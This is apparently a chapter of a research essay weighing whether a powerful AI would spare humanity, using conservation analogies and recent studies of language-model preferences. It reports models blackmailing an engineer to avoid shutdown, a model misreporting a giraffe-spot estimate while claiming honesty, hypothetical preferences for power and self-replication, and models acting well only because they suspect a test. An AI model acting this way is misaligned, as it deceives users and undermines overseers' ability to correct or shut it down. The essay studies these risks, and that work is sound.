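Now suppose the AI listens and stops whenever people object. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this would be a disaster. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about computers that had taken control: "If we’re lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests into account, even if it never does. A dictator who steps in only for people's own good therefore still dominates them. A democratic government also interferes in people's lives, but citizens can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, whereas they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

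Sparrow argues that people would be at the mercy of even a well-designed AI that never wanted to harm them, because it could still harm them if it did want to. To keep people free, its designers would have to make it incapable of ever wanting to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might create one.

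The released condors are in much the same position. María Catalina Porras Peña, who coordinates the Mexican programme, logs every bird in her care and lists the wildlife status of most as "Free". These birds fly where they like, but people track them, and in 2025 the American programme took one released bird back into captivity because of its behaviour.

Sparrow's argument shows that an AI could be as kind as anyone wished and still leave people unable to protect themselves if it changed its mind. It doesn't follow that living under a kind AI would be as bad as dying, and plenty of people have lived good lives under rulers they couldn't remove.

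### Which outcomes count as survival

An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt writes that keeping the Earth habitable takes more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which takes more than *uploading* them (running digital copies of their brains on computers). He thinks uploads might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. He counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection, and he also counts it as death when an AI turns someone into a very different person without their informed consent. This seems like the right test for the people involved, since they have little reason to care whether something descended from them goes on existing.

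Keeping only records of people could take even fewer resources. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI that valued people as relics might keep their brains in amber, or a file describing how their atoms had been arranged. Conservationists already keep similar records. A freezer at a San Diego laboratory holds DNA from about 1,200 condors, roughly twice as many as are alive, but the dead ones have not survived in any sense that would have mattered to them.

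| What an AI might keep | Does humanity survive? | Do people alive today survive? | Nearest case in conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of genes or brains | No | No | Frozen condor DNA |
| A small breeding population | Yes | Very few do | The captive condors |
| Everyone, altered without consent | Arguably | Not as themselves | Proposals to alter mosquitoes |
| Everyone, on land that the AI controls | Yes | Yes, but only while the AI allows it | Nature reserves |
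| Everyone, with the power to stop the AI | Yes | Yes | None |

Musk's chimpanzee example belongs in the fourth row, which is the best outcome that conservation supports. The support is only partial, because people usually set up reserves on whatever land they haven't already taken, and they seldom find new homes for the animals they displaced. Conservation better supports the second row, in which the species survives but almost everyone dies. It doesn't support the last row at all, because animals in a reserve can't overrule its managers.

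## What tests of AI models show about their values and pursuit of resources

The argument from conservation uses humans as a stand-in for capable agents in general. Researchers can now rely less on that analogy by testing AI models directly. The two most important questions are whether models give other beings any weight for their own sake, so that *b* in the sparing rule is above zero, and whether they seek resources or survival that their tasks don't require.

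Most of the tests use language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train these models on human writing, so they aren't independent of the human case, and a model that favours pandas may have learned this from people. But if developers train more powerful systems on human writing too, today's models should be a better guide to those systems than humans are. In this research, a model "prefers" something if it tends to choose it, whether or not it feels anything.

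### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models always pick "A" when they have no preference.

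They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the predicted chance that the model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each *σ*² is 0.5, the model should choose outcome 1 about 84 percent of the time.

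Such scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences like those of the land trust that kept swapping its wood, meadow and marsh. Fewer than 1 percent of all sets of three outcomes formed a circle in the largest models, compared with the quarter that would if a model chose at random.

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to estimate how models value different lives. They asked models about different numbers of people or animals and calculated how many members of one group a model would trade for one member of another. They inferred that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

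Those exchange rates are the weakest part of the study. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, the model could rate lives as equal, but when the researchers removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. Swapping the order of the options only partly solves this problem, because it catches a model that always picks "A" but not one that breaks near-ties the same way every time. A model that makes the same choice ten times out of ten has a consistent preference, but that preference may still be weak.

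Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or buried the questions in software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment context, so a model may have one set of preferences as a coding assistant and another as a news writer.

Later studies have also found that models choose consistently, although *Incoherent Values?* found that their choices did not stay consistent under stricter tests. The most useful replication here is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), because its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

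Some of these preferences are odd. Models avoided long versions of dull tasks, such as alphabetizing words, more than long versions of creative ones. They almost always preferred questions that led to the kind of text they write when they can write anything. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. By the study's estimate, they would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86 percent of the time.

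Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing dull work. If they are right, training can produce preferences that nobody intended, as Christiano's argument about slight kindness requires. But these preferences concern the model's own work, and none would lead it to protect another species.

### Would a model work harder to save a panda?

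Choosing between described outcomes shows what a model says it prefers, much as a survey does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences also act as incentives. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. Scores fitted to the models' choices predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy, and did about as well when the choices were between animals.

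Next, they asked the models to write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The instructions said that if a model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Three other AI models then judged which piece was better without knowing what was at stake.

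The work models did for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A bigger gap between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. When the models were simply told to try hard, their work won 77 percent of the time, so they could have done better.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings are not desires of the kind that drive an animal. This seriously weakens a model's stated fondness for pandas as evidence that it would protect them. But their experiment didn't include the newest frontier models, and one result suggests that models do respond to consequences. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work got worse, winning only 40.5 percent of the time against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained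 models to oppose, so training may have taught these models to hold back from harm without teaching them to work for good outcomes.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a clearer effect in a different kind of task. They asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted to some degree towards the side that benefited the good cause.

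In one run, an estimate below 40 million giraffe spots would have helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its guess for the number of spots on each giraffe several times while insisting that it was being honest, and ended with 36 million. Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

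The two studies are compatible. In the giraffe task, the model can bring about the good outcome just by choosing a different number, whereas the writers had to produce better work in the hope of winning a competition. A preference may be strong enough to change an easy decision but too weak to keep a model working towards a goal. If so, it would resemble the slight care that Christiano described, and would matter only if sparing people meant giving up little and the model faced that choice directly.

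Betley and colleagues' result is another reason not to rely on it, because the model misled the person it was helping. An AI that cares about outcomes, even good ones, may pursue them dishonestly.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests whether one AI model will help another at its own expense. A model can transfer $1,987 to another, which pays for everything on the recipient's list but leaves the giver unable to buy at least one item on its own. The researchers ignored smaller gifts because each giver had $137 left over that it could give away without losing an item. Models made the full transfer in 13.5 percent of sessions when the recipient was a copy of the same model and in 11.5 percent when it was a different model, a difference small enough to be chance. Grok never gave to another Grok, but it gave to other models in about 24 percent of sessions.

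Models sometimes give up one of their goods for another agent, though not necessarily out of kindness. The recipients were live models that could ask for money in their own ways, and the giver may have complied with a persuasive request, as a model trained to be helpful might.

### Booking the bullfight

The tests closest to the human evidence concern animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave models a questionnaire on prejudice against animals, and most scored slightly less prejudiced than the average person. But when the models had to choose between saving one human and saving many animals, they chose the human more consistently than people did. They almost always refused to go along with demeaning statements about cats, dogs and dolphins, but often accepted or expanded on similar statements about pigs, cows and chickens. The models probably learned this distinction from people, who commonly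 make it too.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as travel agents that could search for trips and buy tickets. In one scenario, a user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and never mentioned animals. The model had seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a visit to the cathedral roof. There were thirteen such scenarios, each with four versions that varied the prices, ratings or order of the options. The researchers ran each version three times, which gave 156 bookings or refusals per model.

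An agent that picked at random would have avoided exploiting animals 65 percent of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) scored only 19 percent.

The comparison with random choice may make the models look more callous than they are, because Brazilek and colleagues designed the harmful option to be the best match for each request. An agent that cared only about matching the request would have booked the harmful option nearly every time. The models chose something else in 19 to 65 percent of cases, either because they gave some weight to animal welfare or because they didn't always identify the best match. Nobody has yet tested what human travel agents would book in the same scenarios.

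The results for individual activities are more informative. On average, the models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45 percent of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2 percent. They tended to avoid activities when a large share of the public discussion about them concerns animal welfare. The pattern is tentative because there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that the models had learned which activities people object to, since a general concern for animals would have led them to avoid the camel rides too.

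When the models worked for a company whose stated values included being good to animals, their avoidance rate rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 94 percent, even though the company's instructions didn't mention any particular activity. The models could evidently identify which bookings would harm animals. The rise doesn't show that they valued animal welfare, since a model acting only to satisfy its employer would have changed in the same way.

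In terms of the sparing rule, the models usually gave *b* less weight than matching the user's request. The second company made sparing animals part of the job, which gave the models an instrumental reason to do it. A landowner who spares a woodpecker only because the law requires it has a similar reason.

### Fishing with a partner

Animal welfare isn't the same as conservation, since a tourist's ride can harm a camel without endangering the species. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a game closer to conservation, in which a model and a scripted partner draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery, for up to five rounds. The resource grows back, but if they take too much, it collapses for good. The players see the effect on the environment, but it never counts towards their earnings.

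Abels and colleagues represent a player's preferences as weights on money, equality and the environment. Suppose, for simplicity, that equality has no weight and that taking more fish would earn the player 2 tokens and do 3 units of environmental damage. A player that gives its own money a weight of 0.7 and the environment 0.3 gains 1.4 and loses 0.9, so it takes the fish. With equal weights of 0.5, it gains 1 and loses 1.5, so it leaves them. The environmental weight plays the same role as *b* in the sparing rule.

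A player might also empty the fishery because it doesn't think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated each player's values together with its tendencies to plan only one step ahead, discount the future, repeat itself and make random mistakes. They still used imperfect behaviour as evidence about values, but tried to measure the imperfection and allow for it. This is the right way to handle the incoherence reply, which raises the same problem more generally.

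The researchers tested three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in this game and two others. They also gave the models 15 tests, ten established and five new, that ask directly about trade-offs between money, fairness and the environment. The preferences the models expressed in those tests did not consistently predict what they did in the games. But preferences estimated from one game helped predict behaviour in the others, so the models seem to have some stable priorities that direct questions don't reveal.

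This and the essay contest together give us good reason to discount what models say about nature. We also discount surveys of people, but American spending on endangered species at least tends to follow their answers.

### Power on paper

Instrumental convergence would predict that models value things that are useful for many goals. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value anything as a means to something else. They wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good outcome. In one, for example, working hard made a promotion more likely. Larger models ranked the starting points in a way that was closer to what we would expect if they valued them for the outcomes they led to. This pattern broke down when the researchers reversed the odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely. That suggests the models' rankings follow realistic causes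 and effects, though it may also mean that they follow familiar associations and ignore the odds they were given.

The same study scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion. Larger models increasingly disliked power that required physical force, although a few capable ones still favoured it. Many models also moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied. The larger the model, the more it disliked outcomes that would reverse its strongest preferences.

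These results resemble two of Omohundro's drives, acquiring resources and protecting one's goals. The dislike of force fits the weaker hypothesis *W* better than *S*, since the models favour power but dislike some ways of getting it. But all these choices were hypothetical, and the essay contest showed that a model can rank an outcome highly and do nothing to bring it about. We also can't tell whether the models favour power because it would help them achieve something else. People write a great deal about wanting power and fearing change, and a model could learn those attitudes as terminal values.

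### Blackmail to stay switched on

Actions are more informative than rankings, and the best-known experiments concern survival. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers tools and a goal in fictional workplaces. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to a company summary quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*.

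This looks like instrumental convergence. In these scenarios, the model has a strong goal, shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal, and it can avoid shutdown by acting unethically. Thorstad's Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would take such an opportunity, and some models did.

One objection is that Anthropic staged the scenarios to produce a striking result. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team saying the purpose was to have something to show policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". A staged test can still show what a model would do in such a situation, but not how often the situation would arise or how often the model would behave this way in ordinary work.

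A deeper objection is that the models were playing a role. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely accept this about Anthropic's own models. They think safety training hadn't covered situations in which Claude acts with tools, so Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction it was trained on.

Two results support them. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect how useful it is to stay switched on, so a purely instrumental calculation would have given the same result under either name. Further training on fictional stories about AIs that behave well also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

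The experiments are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they first appear, because the models may have been copying characters who want to survive. But a blackmail email can harm the engineer even if the model sent it in imitation of a villain, and a model that imitates power-hungry characters might gather power without having worked out why power would be useful.

In these scenarios, the model also needs to stay on to finish its assigned task, so blackmail doesn't show that it wants to survive for any other reason. A model that blackmails someone only to stay on hasn't tried to collect more money, computers or influence than its job requires. The experiments therefore provide evidence about Goal Pursuit but almost no evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

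### Do trained values travel?

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to the same company summary. How much this result means depends on how Anthropic achieved it. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and measured how often the models then resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

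Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the figure fell to about 3 percent. They then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as their largest set of resisted temptations while using a small fraction of the training text, and it did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour.

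The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues found that such improvements lasted through later training.

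They also found a case where a good score on the blackmail test was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on situations like the test.

Some kinds of training carry over much better than others, at least on a few tests of older models. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of conversations, and it didn't stop the blackmail. Most of the AI travel agents bought tickets to see exploited animals unless their employer had told them that it cared about animal welfare. Both results are reasons to doubt that a model that is kind in conversation will be kind when it runs a factory.

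These results are consistent with Christiano's hope that training might leave an AI with some lasting kindness, but they aren't strong enough to rely on. Human kindness lasted when people moved from small bands to cities. Researchers have shown that values trained in giving advice can carry over to handling a fictional office crisis, which is encouraging but a much smaller change in circumstances.

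### Raising the stakes

None of these models could have taken over anything. The most any of them could gain was a list of goods, a finished task or a few more hours switched on. In the sparing rule, *g* was small, and many of the models had people who could stop them, which adds to *c*. An AI with far more power could gain much more from taking what others use, and might face almost no cost in doing so. A *b* large enough to make a model spare others in these tests may be far too small to make that AI spare them.

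The evidence from humans has the same gap, since nobody has ever had the chance to take everything. But models are in some ways easier to test than people. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, raise the imaginary stakes step by step, and repeat the test on each new generation of models. If models kept sparing others as the stakes rose, that would be better evidence than anything we can get from watching humans.

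The result would still depend on whether the models believed the stakes were real. Brazilek and colleagues had another AI read 3,120 transcripts of their travel agents, and it found no sign that any agent suspected a test. This is only partly reassuring, because that AI could find only suspicions the agents had written down, and the giraffe experiment shows that what models write about their reasons can be wrong. A model might behave well in a simulated takeover only because it privately suspected a test, and researchers can't check by giving it a real chance to take over.
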